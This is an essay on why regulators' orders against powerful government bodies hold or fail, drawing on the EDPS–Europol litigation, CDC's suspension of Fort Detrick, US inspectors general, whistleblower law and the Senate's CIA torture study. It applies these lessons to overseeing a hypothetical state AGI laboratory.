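The European Commission had proposed a new Europol law in December 2020, three months after the admonishment, so lawmakers already had a suitable bill when the order arrived. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added transitional provisions to it. The new law came into force on 28 June 2022, less than six months after the order and about six months before Europol's deadline for clearing the old data.

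Articles 74a and 74b of the new Europol Regulation let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets that they had already given it, according to eucrim's *EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation*. The law legalised much of what the regulator had found unlawful, provided that the country that had supplied the data agreed. It did not cancel the regulator's order by name or abolish the regulator's powers.

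The EDPS sued Parliament and the Council in September 2022, saying the two articles "threaten the independence of the EDPS", according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*. If lawmakers can reverse a regulator's orders after the fact, the regulator has to consider whether they are likely to do so before it issues one. But elected lawmakers are entitled to decide that a rule was too strict, and a regulator that could prevent them from changing it would itself be making the law.

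The courts never ruled on that argument, because the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible in September 2023. The EDPS had argued that the new law in effect annulled its order (Wahl, 2023, *General Court*). The judges held that the law did not change the regulator's own legal position, and that an administrative decision could not limit what the legislature might do afterwards.

The EDPS appealed. In May 2025 an advocate general, a court officer who gives judges an independent opinion before they rule, concluded that the EDPS did have a right to sue. According to Riehle, the EDPS relied partly on a 1990 judgment about institutional balance, the principle that each EU body must respect the powers of the others. That judgment had let the European Parliament sue to protect its own powers, although the treaties did not then list it among the bodies entitled to bring such a case.

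On 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the appeal. According to Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, the judges pointed out that the EDPS is not a constitutional body and so has a limited mandate. The EDPS therefore had to show, as a private person or company would, that the law directly affected its own legal position, but it had formally lost no powers.

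The Swedish digital-rights writer Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, complains that this ignores the EDPS's purpose, which is to protect other people's data rather than its own position. He also notes that the Court did not rule the new law valid or decide whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights. Others could still raise those questions, but the bodies that may challenge an EU law without showing that it affects them are the member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and most of them had proposed this law or voted for it. The people in the datasets could also try, but many do not know that Europol has their data.

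The dispute over Europol's data has continued since the defeat. Alexandersson accuses Europol of repeatedly storing large amounts of personal data unlawfully. The EU is considering a proposal that would give Europol much wider access to personal data and expand the use of AI in policing, according to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026).

### Why only one order held

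CDC got its way despite having less formal independence than the EDPS, so formal independence does not explain the difference. CDC and the Army both answer to the president, who could have told CDC to relent, whereas only the Court of Justice can remove the supervisor at the EDPS before the end of a five-year term.

Registration helps to explain why the Army complied. Once CDC had suspended the institute, research could not resume until the Army persuaded CDC that it had fixed the problems. Europol, by contrast, could keep the old data for a year by doing nothing, and its supporters used that time to change the law. The EDPS also took almost three years to issue its order after opening its inquiry, while CDC suspended the institute within weeks of inspecting it.

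But registration could not have stopped lawmakers from intervening. Congress could have exempted the Army from the programme, just as it exempted the Tellico Dam from environmental law. If the EDPS had been able to suspend Europol's right to hold large datasets, Parliament and the Council could still have passed the same articles, probably faster, because police forces would have lost access to the data at once. So although registration gives the operator a reason to comply quickly, it also encourages the operator's allies to intervene quickly.

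A visible physical hazard seems less important than one might expect. CDC suspended the institute before the public knew about the leaks, so it was not responding to public alarm. The hazard may have mattered more afterwards, because leaking wastewater from a germ laboratory in the middle of a city is easy to understand, and few politicians would want to campaign for a reversal. Europol's breach posed no similar hazard. It was a small intrusion on each of a great many people, most of whom had no way to notice it.

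Having other laboratories to regulate probably helped CDC in two ways. Some of the halted research could continue elsewhere, although the institute had facilities that the Army could not easily replace. CDC also had to apply the same rules to more than 200 laboratories, and universities would have had good reason to object if it had excused the Army for failures that would have closed their own laboratories. Europol has no equivalent at EU level, so the EDPS could not send Europol's work elsewhere or point to a similar agency that followed the rule.

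The political value of the work explains more. National police forces had supplied the data and wanted Europol to analyse it, and their governments sit in the Council, which helps to write EU law. Those who stood to lose from the order therefore took a direct part in changing it. Few agencies could be better placed than Europol to win the kind of political appeal that Konisky and Teodoro describe. The Army also has powerful supporters in Congress, but Van Hollen, who represented the institute's state, asked about exposures as well as the interrupted research.

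The Army needed its allies less because it could obey CDC without giving up anything permanently. Once it had repaired a wastewater system and trained its staff, it could resume studying plague. Europol maintained that it needed the unsorted data for its work, so the order threatened that work. A suspended laboratory keeps its samples, whereas an agency that erases a dataset may not be able to get it back, so it will fight the order much harder.

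Two cases cannot show how much each of these differences mattered, especially as they come from different legal systems. The last two differences seem the most convincing, because they explain why Europol's supporters made the effort to change the law and the Army's did not.

### Which conditions an AGI laboratory would share

A state AGI laboratory would resemble Europol in the ways that are hardest to change. Its work would have enormous political value, and the government that wanted the model would also have great influence over the law. The danger would be mostly invisible before an accident. If the state had also stopped private companies from training frontier models, no other laboratory could continue the work or show that the rules were workable.

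A legislature could make registration with the regulator a condition of holding the weights of any model above a certain capability, as it already is for holding anthrax. If the rule also covered private companies, the regulator would gain experience at laboratories with less political protection, and the companies would have a reason to complain if the regulator excused the government's own laboratory.

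The enforcer could also choose orders that the laboratory can obey without abandoning its purpose. Suppose inspectors find that researchers have been running a powerful model with its monitoring switched off. An order to delete the model would destroy the result of a very expensive training run, and the laboratory's managers would immediately appeal to the president or the legislature. An order to put the weights in secure storage until the monitoring works again would give the managers a reason to comply, because they could then resume using the model. Storage would not be a complete remedy, because thieves can steal stored weights, as they can stored anthrax, and some models may be too dangerous to keep. In those cases the enforcer would have to order deletion and expect the laboratory to resist.

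Even a temporary halt would be harder to sustain than it was at Fort Detrick. Eight months is a long time in AI, where a leading laboratory may release several models in a year. CDC's suspension also covered every project involving select agents, however well run. An equally broad halt at an AGI laboratory could interrupt research on controlling the model, so the enforcer should be able to exempt that research. It could then let the rest resume in stages, as CDC did in November 2019, so that managers would regain some of their work with each repair they made.

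## Inspectors general inside secret programmes

A regulator can halt dangerous work only if it knows about it. An inspector general is more likely than an outside regulator to discover such work, because the office is inside the department and its investigators already hold security clearances. Inspectors general documented serious abuses in the CIA's secret prisons and examined the National Security Agency's secret surveillance, but they had no legal power to stop either.

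### What the 1978 Act provides

The Inspector General Act of 1978 created the modern office of inspector general. In the largest departments, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the nominee. The inspector general has a right to see the department's records. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* explains that investigators can search a department's cloud data systems themselves instead of asking officials to send files. At an AGI laboratory, they could read the logs of a training run without first alerting the managers.

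Inspectors general can also subpoena documents, but not from federal agencies. If officials refuse to hand over records, the inspector general has to complain to the department head and to Congress, which controls the department's funding. Just Security describes how Congress used its control over the funding of the Commerce Department's general counsel to obtain records that the department had threatened to withhold. An inspector general at an AGI laboratory could therefore subpoena documents from a contractor but not from civil servants.

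Employees can report problems to a hotline. Managers may not punish an employee for a complaint unless the employee knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, according to the Act's text on GovInfo.

Twice a year, the department head must send the inspector general's report to Congress, and may add comments but not change it. If the inspector general finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must forward a special report to Congress within seven days.

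But an inspector general can only recommend changes. The Act bars department heads from giving the office any responsibility for running programmes, because the office would then have to audit its own decisions.

In late 1989, the CIA became the last major agency to get a statutory inspector general. *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (Kaiser, 1989) found that Congress gave the new office more autonomy than the in-house one it replaced, but less than its counterparts in other departments.

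### How a department head can block an inquiry

A department head generally may not stop an inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation (FedLexGraph, *Inspectors General*), but Congress made exceptions for departments that handle the most sensitive secrets. The table draws on the statutes as reproduced by GovInfo, Justia and PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*.

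| Who can block | What they can block | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Secretary | Audits, investigations, subpoenas and access to information | The work needs information on operational plans, intelligence, certain criminal inquiries, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security |
| CIA Director | Audits, inspections, investigations and subpoenas | "Vital national security interests" |
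| Director of National Intelligence | Audits, inspections, investigations and reviews | "Vital national security interests" |
| Energy Secretary | Access to secret nuclear data and intelligence | Protecting national security |

Congress is supposed to hear about each use of these powers. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies, must notify the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). The CIA Director must send a classified statement of reasons. At the Pentagon, the inspector general must report the block, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*.

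Under these clauses, it would matter which department owned an AGI laboratory. The Defense Secretary could easily argue that disclosing a model's weights would threaten national security. The Energy Secretary would have a harder time, because the weights are not obviously nuclear data or intelligence, unless the model had been trained on such material.

The duty to notify Congress applies only when a department head formally invokes the power, so an official who wants to avoid attention can delay instead. According to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, the Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference".

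### The CIA's secret prisons

The CIA began interrogating terrorism suspects at secret foreign sites in 2002. Its inspector general, John Helgerson, learned of the programme that November, when the head of its clandestine service told Helgerson's office about it and the death of a prisoner, Gul Rahman, in Afghanistan. By then CIA interrogators had waterboarded another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, at least 83 times. In January 2003 the same official asked the office to investigate unauthorised methods at another site. Other employees told the office they feared that the CIA was violating human rights, and Helgerson opened a review.

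The office interviewed more than 100 people and examined more than 38,000 pages of documents. Its report, finished in May 2004, described an officer threatening a hooded prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, with a handgun and a running power drill. It counted 183 uses of the waterboard on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, and found that interrogators used far more water than the Justice Department had been led to expect when it approved the technique. The report concluded that the programme had produced useful intelligence, but found no evidence that the plots uncovered by the programme were imminent.

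Radsan (2010) titled a study of the CIA inspector general's office *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, and Helgerson's review deserves the praise. His staff established what had happened inside a programme that hardly anyone in Congress knew about, a decade before the Senate published the summary of its own study.

The report had less effect on the programme. The CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended the harsh techniques in June 2004, but the agency resumed most of them within months, after the Justice Department approved them again. The CIA had already stopped waterboarding in March 2003, before the report. It had issued its first formal interrogation guidelines in January 2003, the month the review began. The review may have encouraged these earlier changes, although a prisoner's death was reason enough to make them. The programme formally ended only when a new president took office in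 2009.

Hardly anyone was punished. The Justice Department declined to prosecute over the gun and the drill. A CIA panel recommended a ten-day unpaid suspension for the officer who ran the site where Gul Rahman died, but a senior official overruled it. A special prosecutor later re-examined deaths in custody and closed the last cases in 2012 without charges. David Passaro, a contractor, went to prison for beating an Afghan prisoner who later died, but the beating took place at a military base, not a secret prison.

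In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office after officers complained that its investigations were slow and unfair. Early the next year the inspector general, John Helgerson, agreed to appoint an ombudsman to hear such complaints and an official to check the quality of reports. People under investigation are entitled to fair treatment, and neither change was unreasonable in itself. But Hayden was investigating an office whose job included investigating his agency, and every investigator there could see the risk of upsetting management.

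### Ten months outside the surveillance programme

Hayden had earlier run the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the agency to collect some Americans' international communications, and records of many domestic ones, without warrants. The White House controlled who could know about the programme and did not give the NSA's inspector general access until August 2002.

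The office's draft history, written in 2009 and leaked by Edward Snowden, gives several explanations for the delay. An NSA lawyer said the president would not allow the inspector general to join sooner. Hayden thought it had seemed inappropriate to include the inspector general while the programme was new and might not last. Joel Brenner, who had become inspector general only in April 2002, suspected that officials had been reluctant to admit a newcomer.

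For ten months, therefore, nobody independent of the programme's management checked whether analysts followed even the president's rules. In early 2003 the office discovered that the NSA had failed to report breaches to the proper oversight body because nobody on that body was cleared to read about them. Brenner then advised Hayden to report violations to the president.

Brenner, the NSA's inspector general, gained access to the programme but not to the Justice Department's legal opinion on it, which the vice president's lawyer refused to show the NSA. He could therefore check whether analysts obeyed the authorisation, but not whether it was lawful. Justice Department lawyers who could read the opinion found serious flaws in it. Bush changed the programme in March 2004 after senior officials threatened to resign, so the correction came from people whose legal authority the president needed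 rather than from the inspector general.

A law creating an AGI laboratory could give the inspector general automatic access to the programme from the day it starts, including to the safety case and any legal opinions.

### The dismissals of 2025 and what followed

During the surveillance programme, the NSA's director chose the agency's inspector general. In 2014 Congress made the post a presidential appointment requiring Senate confirmation. Robert Storch, the first person appointed this way, later became the Pentagon's inspector general and lost that job in January 2025.

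Storch was one of 17 inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed on 24 January 2025. They included all but two of the Cabinet departments' inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The White House also tried to dismiss a Treasury official from an inspector general's post that the official did not hold, Lawfare reports.

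The law allowed the president to dismiss inspectors general for almost any reason, but required 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed explanation for each dismissal. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). Reyes reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

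Reyes then paused the case to wait for *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials. In July 2026 the judge told both sides to prepare for the next stage, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The plaintiffs may still receive back pay. But even if the notice requirement survives *Slaughter*, an inspector general the president wants to remove can expect to stay in office only about 30 days longer.

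CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* reports that 55% of the 38 presidentially appointed inspector general posts were vacant at the end of 2025. The government has since filled some, and Senate committees held hearings or votes on six more nominees in one week around the start of December 2026, as Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026) reports. Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

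Appointing new inspectors general has not necessarily restored independence. Cheryl Mason, the inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to its secretary. NOTUS reports that Mason cut sections on the loss of doctors from a report, and stopped issuing public alerts after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Mason told NOTUS that the alerts had little effect, that the office remained independent and that Mason had made the final decisions. At the Education Department, the acting inspector general complained of "unreasonable denials" of access, and Trump replaced her soon afterwards.

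The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department also lost 19% of its staff between the end of 2024 and July 2026 (Newhouse, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, 2026). The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that these offices are completing fewer audits and investigations. The Partnership revised its analysis in August to account for some reports being delayed by government shutdowns.

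None of these changes required a department head to invoke national security. An AGI laboratory's owner could keep the inspector general's office open with all its legal powers, but appoint someone who preferred to raise problems privately.

### Inspectors general for one programme

Congress sometimes creates a temporary inspector general for a single programme. It set up two in 2008, one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the other for the rescue of American banks. The Afghanistan office identified at least $26 billion of waste, fraud and abuse, and its investigations led to more than 160 criminal convictions. The bank rescue office's investigations led to more than 300 convictions and recovered over $11 billion.

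These figures are impressive, but most of the people convicted were bankers, contractors and others who had stolen or lied for money. The officials who designed the programmes faced little more than criticism. For more than a decade the Afghanistan office reported that projects were failing, but Congress kept funding them. After the American withdrawal in 2021, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development stopped cooperating with the office for a time.

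A special inspector general would still suit an AGI laboratory better than a department's ordinary one, and one design for a US AGI project includes the post. The office could hire people who understand machine learning, and it could concentrate on a model's safety tests without also having to audit the department's travel expenses. But the president could dismiss a special inspector general as easily as an ordinary one.

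Some reformers would therefore move inspectors general out of the departments. Then-Senator Heidi Heitkamp proposed putting them in a single agency acting as an extension of Congress and GAO, according to ExecutiveGov. Just Security makes a similar case for moving them to the legislative branch. GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. After *Slaughter*, a post like this may give an American watchdog the best legal protection available.

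The move would probably strip inspectors general of their powers to make arrests and carry out searches, because the Supreme Court has held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive powers. Losing direct access to records would be worse. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the agency had not started some investigations in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere".

In a compartmented programme, I think losing access to the files is more serious than the threat of dismissal. A dismissed inspector general leaves behind staff who have read the files, whereas an outsider may never see them.

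 Congress could reduce the risk by withholding the laboratory's money until the watchdog had access.

### The route for whistleblowers

An engineer who discovers a breach at a secret laboratory cannot lawfully give classified evidence to a newspaper, but a 1998 law lets staff of the intelligence agencies and their contractors report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to Congress. The employee first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Otherwise, the employee may still approach the committees, but must first get the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely.

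The agency head can therefore delay a complaint at either stage, even if they are its subject. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks and released it only after a public row. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. POGO's *Former Inspectors General Call on Congress to Pass Overdue Reforms* recounts that eight senators from both parties objected, saying inspectors general should lose their jobs only for wrongdoing or failure to perform.

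The Director's office was still accusing Atkinson in 2026 of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses (ODNI, 2026). Second-hand evidence is a reason for caution, but an inspector general has only two weeks at this stage and does not have to prove the complaint.

A complaint about another Director, Tulsi Gabbard, took much longer to reach Congress. An employee filed it in May 2025, and senior members received it on 2 February 2026, according to a letter from Sen. Warner's office (2026). The ordinary steps for a credible complaint take three weeks. The Associated Press' *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* reports that, according to Gabbard's office, the inspector general's office had found this one not credible. Without a finding of credibility, the complaint could not go to Congress until Gabbard provided security instructions. She said that her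 acting general counsel had never told her they were outstanding. The law was meant to let Congress judge for itself whether the complaint was baseless.

Using the official route can also be risky. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the Pentagon inspector general's auditors examine a wasteful surveillance project in the early 2000s. He also talked to a reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents. The case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career.

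AGI researchers might not be able to use this route. At the Pentagon, it covers the NSA, three other intelligence agencies and their contractors, according to GovInfo. A laboratory elsewhere in the government might fall outside the law, and a failed safety test might not concern an "intelligence activity", as the law requires. The law also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, which managers could use to dismiss a researcher's concern that a safety case is unconvincing. Congress could fix this by listing specific breaches that staff could report directly to a cleared committee, such as running a model with its monitoring switched off.

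### Finding a breach and stopping it

Inspectors general can be very good at finding breaches once they are inside a programme. Helgerson's review depended on access to CIA records and on employees who were willing to talk, and few outside regulators could count on either. But the CIA and NSA inspectors general both arrived late and depended on others to let them into the programmes or tell them what was happening. An inspector general who owes the job to the laboratory's strongest supporter may also choose not to investigate.

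Inspectors general are much weaker as enforcers. A Senate minority staff report, cited by Just Security, estimated that agencies could save up to $175 billion by carrying out recommendations from the inspectors general whom Trump dismissed. The estimate comes from the president's political opponents, but it suggests that agencies leave a great deal of advice unused. Individuals often receive light penalties too. The Hill describes a federal employee who received a reprimand and ethics training after she helped award her husband's company contracts worth $987,000 without disclosing the connection.

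Congress could link the inspector general's office to a separate regulator with stronger powers. If an inspector general reported that an AGI laboratory had falsified a safety test, for example, the law could suspend the laboratory's licence to use the tested model after seven days unless the regulator reviewed the evidence and renewed the licence. A mistaken report could interrupt harmless work for a while. The president would also have even more reason to choose a compliant inspector general, so staff should be able to take the same evidence directly to the regulator.

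## Cleared legislative committees and the CIA interrogation programme

An inspector general's findings change little unless someone with power over the agency acts on them. Congress has that power because it sets agencies' budgets and writes the laws that bind them. But most members never see secret programmes and rely on cleared committees, small groups of legislators who may read classified material on behalf of the rest. The Senate Intelligence Committee eventually produced a far longer account of the CIA's secret prisons than the agency's inspector general had, but its full membership first heard of the interrogation methods four years after the CIA began using them.

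### What a cleared committee hears and what it can do

Members of Congress may see secrets without a background check because they are elected, but their staff need security clearances. The Senate and House intelligence committees meet mostly behind closed doors, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may in extraordinary circumstances tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber, and the senior Democrat and Republican on each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for doing so and send the other committee members a general description.

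A leader who hears a secret this way may be unable to do much with it. Officials may also forbid leaders to take notes. In *Additional Views*, Rockefeller describes becoming the Senate committee's vice chairman in 2003 and receiving briefings on the CIA's prisons that explained almost nothing. The CIA rejected his follow-up questions, and at times he could not consult the committee's lawyer or other staff. He concluded that he was part of a "box checking exercise" that would let the administration claim it had briefed Congress. In July 2003, he wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney about the National Security Agency's secret surveillance, protesting that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without help. Most legislators would have the same difficulty with a briefing on a new AI model.

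A committee cannot order an agency to stop a programme. It can write a restriction into a spending or intelligence bill, but the bill has to pass both houses and the president can veto it. Senators can also use confirmations to press officials for answers. In 2013, when the CIA's general counsel, Stephen Preston, needed the Senate's approval for a job at the Pentagon, Senator Mark Udall sent him written questions. Preston conceded in reply that CIA briefings to the committee had included "inaccurate information".

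The committees' last source of leverage is publicity. Senate rules allow secrets to be published over the president's objection, but only after a full Senate vote, so committees usually negotiate with the agency instead.

### Four years without the full committee

Bob Graham, the committee's chairman in 2002, asked about the interrogations after a first briefing that September. According to *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study* (Feinstein, 2014), the CIA put him off until he left the committee at the end of the year. In May 2004, after photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, a senior CIA official assured the committee that the agency's interrogations were nothing like that. Rockefeller tried and failed to start an investigation. In 2005 he asked for more than 100 documents cited in the inspector general's review, and the CIA refused.

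The full committee first heard of the harsh techniques on 6 September 2006, hours before President Bush told the public about the prisons. Michael Hayden had become the CIA's director that year, after all but two of the prisoners had entered the programme, according to *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014).

Once more legislators knew about the programme, Congress passed a bill in early 2008 that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, but President Bush vetoed it. The CIA had last used the harsh techniques in December 2007, according to *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (Brennan, 2014), and President Obama banned them in January 2009. Telling the whole committee in 2002 might have led Congress to try to stop the programme earlier, but Bush could have vetoed that bill too.

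### Six million pages

The committee's investigation began after the New York Times revealed in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations. Hayden told the committee that written cables were an adequate record of what the tapes had shown, and offered to let it read the cables. Two staff members spent many months of nights and weekends reading them. They found far harsher treatment than the CIA had described, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

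The CIA would not send its files to the Senate. Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, explains that committee staff had to work in a building the agency leased in northern Virginia. Outside contractors read every page several times before the staff could see it, to catch irrelevant documents and any the president might want to withhold. Feinstein, who chaired the committee by then, called this slow and very expensive. The CIA put the cost of the whole study at more than $40 million, part of which paid for the agency's own precautions.

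A small team read more than six million pages and wrote a study of about 6,700 pages, with 38,000 footnotes. The committee approved it by nine votes to six in December 2012. The study found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. It also found that the interrogation techniques were more brutal than the CIA had admitted, that the agency had managed the programme badly, and that it had given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress.

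To test whether the techniques worked, the staff checked 20 successes that the CIA had credited to them, such as foiled plots and captured terrorists, against the records. Feinstein told the Senate that in every case the government already had the information from another source, the prisoner's information had played no part, or the plot was not a real threat.

The CIA relied on two psychologists to design the interrogations, carry some of them out and judge whether they worked, and it paid them and their company more than $80 million. A state AGI laboratory would create the same conflict of interest if it let the contractor that trained a model also certify its safety tests.

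### The CIA's reply and the minority's objections

The CIA answered in June 2013 with 122 pages of comments. It accepted that it had managed the programme poorly at first, but said it had corrected the failures by early 2003. When the committee published its summary, CIA director John Brennan again admitted mistakes but denied that the agency had "systematically and intentionally" misled anyone, according to Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014). He also pointed out that the Justice Department had judged the techniques lawful at the time.

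Six Republican members wrote a dissent complaining that the committee had interviewed no witnesses, given members too little time to read the study before voting, and made no recommendations. The complaint about witnesses is the most serious. Feinstein replied that a criminal investigation had made interviews impossible, because CIA employees risked incriminating themselves and the agency would not tell them to take part. Her staff had instead used records of interviews by the inspector general and the CIA's oral historians, including one with former director George Tenet.

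But the Justice Department closed its investigation in August 2012, more than two years before publication. The foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) says the research was complete by then and the study largely finished. That explains why the first version had no interviews, but it is a weaker excuse for their absence from the published version, because the staff kept revising the text until 2014.

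The dissenters also thought the techniques had worked. Chambliss (2014), in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, gives the example of Abu Zubaydah, who identified another al-Qaeda member, Jose Padilla, under FBI questioning. The committee's study credited the FBI agents' friendly approach, but interrogators had kept Abu Zubaydah awake for more than 126 of the previous 136 hours. This is a good reason to doubt that account, though it does not show that he would have kept silent if they had let him sleep.

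Chambliss also maintained that the CIA had regularly kept Congress informed. For the years before September 2006, this is true only if "Congress" can mean a few leaders, some of whom could not consult their own staff. For an AGI laboratory, the law should specify in advance who must be informed.

### The search of the committee's computers

The committee's staff did their research on a computer network that the CIA had built and maintained. Feinstein and Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, had agreed in letters that the committee would have its own walled-off drive, which no one at the CIA except its technicians could enter. In 2010 the staff noticed documents disappearing. The CIA had removed about 920 documents or pages on two occasions, and it apologised that May.

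That same year, the staff used a search tool the CIA had given them and found drafts of an internal review that Panetta had ordered. According to Feinstein, the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing, including some that the CIA later disputed in its official reply. The staff blacked out the sensitive names in a printed portion and took it to the Senate. The letters required them to submit it to the CIA first, so the agency had some grounds for complaint.

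In January 2014 two CIA lawyers who suspected that the staff had the review sent technicians into the committee's drive three times to look for it. Brennan learned of the wider inquiry on 14 January and ordered it to stop. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes how the agency's security office continued anyway, running keyword searches and reconstructing some of the staff's emails. It also describes how the CIA's acting general counsel, relying on false information from colleagues, reported the staff to the Justice Department in February for possible hacking.

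The inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly entered the drive or caused others to do so and that the accusation against the staff had no factual basis. Brennan then apologised to the committee's leaders (*CIA director reverses himself on Senate spying*, 2014). The Justice Department declined to investigate either side.

Nobody at the CIA lost their job over it. Brennan appointed a review board of three CIA officers, a former White House lawyer and a former senator, Evan Bayh, who chaired it. The board concluded that the five had acted reasonably in investigating a possible security breach, because no clear agreement covered the situation (CIA, 2015). The inspector general had found a "common understanding" that the drive was off limits to everyone but technicians maintaining the network. The board sensibly advised putting such agreements in a formal document, but a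 committee overseeing an AGI laboratory would do better to keep its notes and emails on computers that the laboratory does not run.

### Publication without prosecutions

In April 2014 the committee voted to publish the study's summary. The executive branch decided which passages to black out, and in August it returned a version with 15% of the text redacted. Feinstein said this made the study impossible to follow. After four months of negotiation over more than 400 passages, the executive branch agreed to release about 93% of the text. The committee published it on 9 December, weeks before Republicans took control of the Senate.

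A single election can change a committee's priorities. Feinstein had sent copies of the full study, which is still classified, to the executive branch so that officials could learn from the programme's mistakes. The new chairman, Richard Burr, who had signed the dissent, asked for them back, and in 2017 several agencies returned theirs.

The Justice Department had already closed its last cases over deaths in custody and did not reopen them after the study appeared. The committee had more influence on the law. Feinstein warned in the foreword that a future president could cancel Obama's ban "with the stroke of a pen". In November 2015 Congress wrote the limits into a defence act, nearly eight years after the CIA last used the techniques.

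### A nuclear committee that became a promoter

Congress once had a cleared committee with much greater powers, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission from 1946 to 1977. The commission made nuclear weapons and both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The committee had nine members from each chamber and handled almost all nuclear legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress.

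The joint committee employed about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees only four professionals and six clerks. It could also demand information before the commission had reached a decision. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee, such as sharing nuclear data with another country, and wait 30 days so that the committee could block them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress may not veto executive decisions without passing a law. But a law can still require an agency to report its plans and wait, which would give a committee time to object before a training run began.

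The committee used these powers mainly to expand the nuclear programme. Its members believed in nuclear power, defended the commission from critics elsewhere in Congress and pushed it to build more than it wanted to. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had so much influence over the committee that it shocked Senator Stuart Symington when he joined in 1971. Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had.

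Because of secrecy, few other legislators knew enough to challenge the joint committee's enthusiasm. In the 1970s, critics inside and outside Congress argued that the government was neglecting reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. The campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

The same could easily happen to an AGI committee. The legislators most eager to join would probably be those who most wanted their country to build AGI first, or who had a data centre in their district. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the same access to the laboratory's files to a second committee that has no role in funding or promoting the laboratory.

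### Cutting off Total Information Awareness

Congress can sometimes stop a programme by refusing to fund it. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing Total Information Awareness, a set of tools to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and card payments, for signs of terrorism. The project was public, and people from both parties objected that it threatened privacy. Congress restricted it in February 2003, and in September ended its funding and closed the office that ran it.

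The same law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, under a classified part of the budget. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two of the main components had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency and been renamed. Congress had written the exception itself, so this was not necessarily defiance. But the public, and probably most of the legislators who had voted to end the project, could not tell how much of it survived.

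Campaigners could fight Total Information Awareness because they knew it existed, but before 2005 hardly anyone outside the government knew enough about the CIA's prisons to campaign against them. A spending ban on a secret AGI project would therefore need to describe the forbidden activity rather than name the project. For example, a ban on unlicensed training of any model above a given amount of computation would still apply if the work moved to another agency. The spending ban would also have to cover classified budgets explicitly.

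### Making the government ask first

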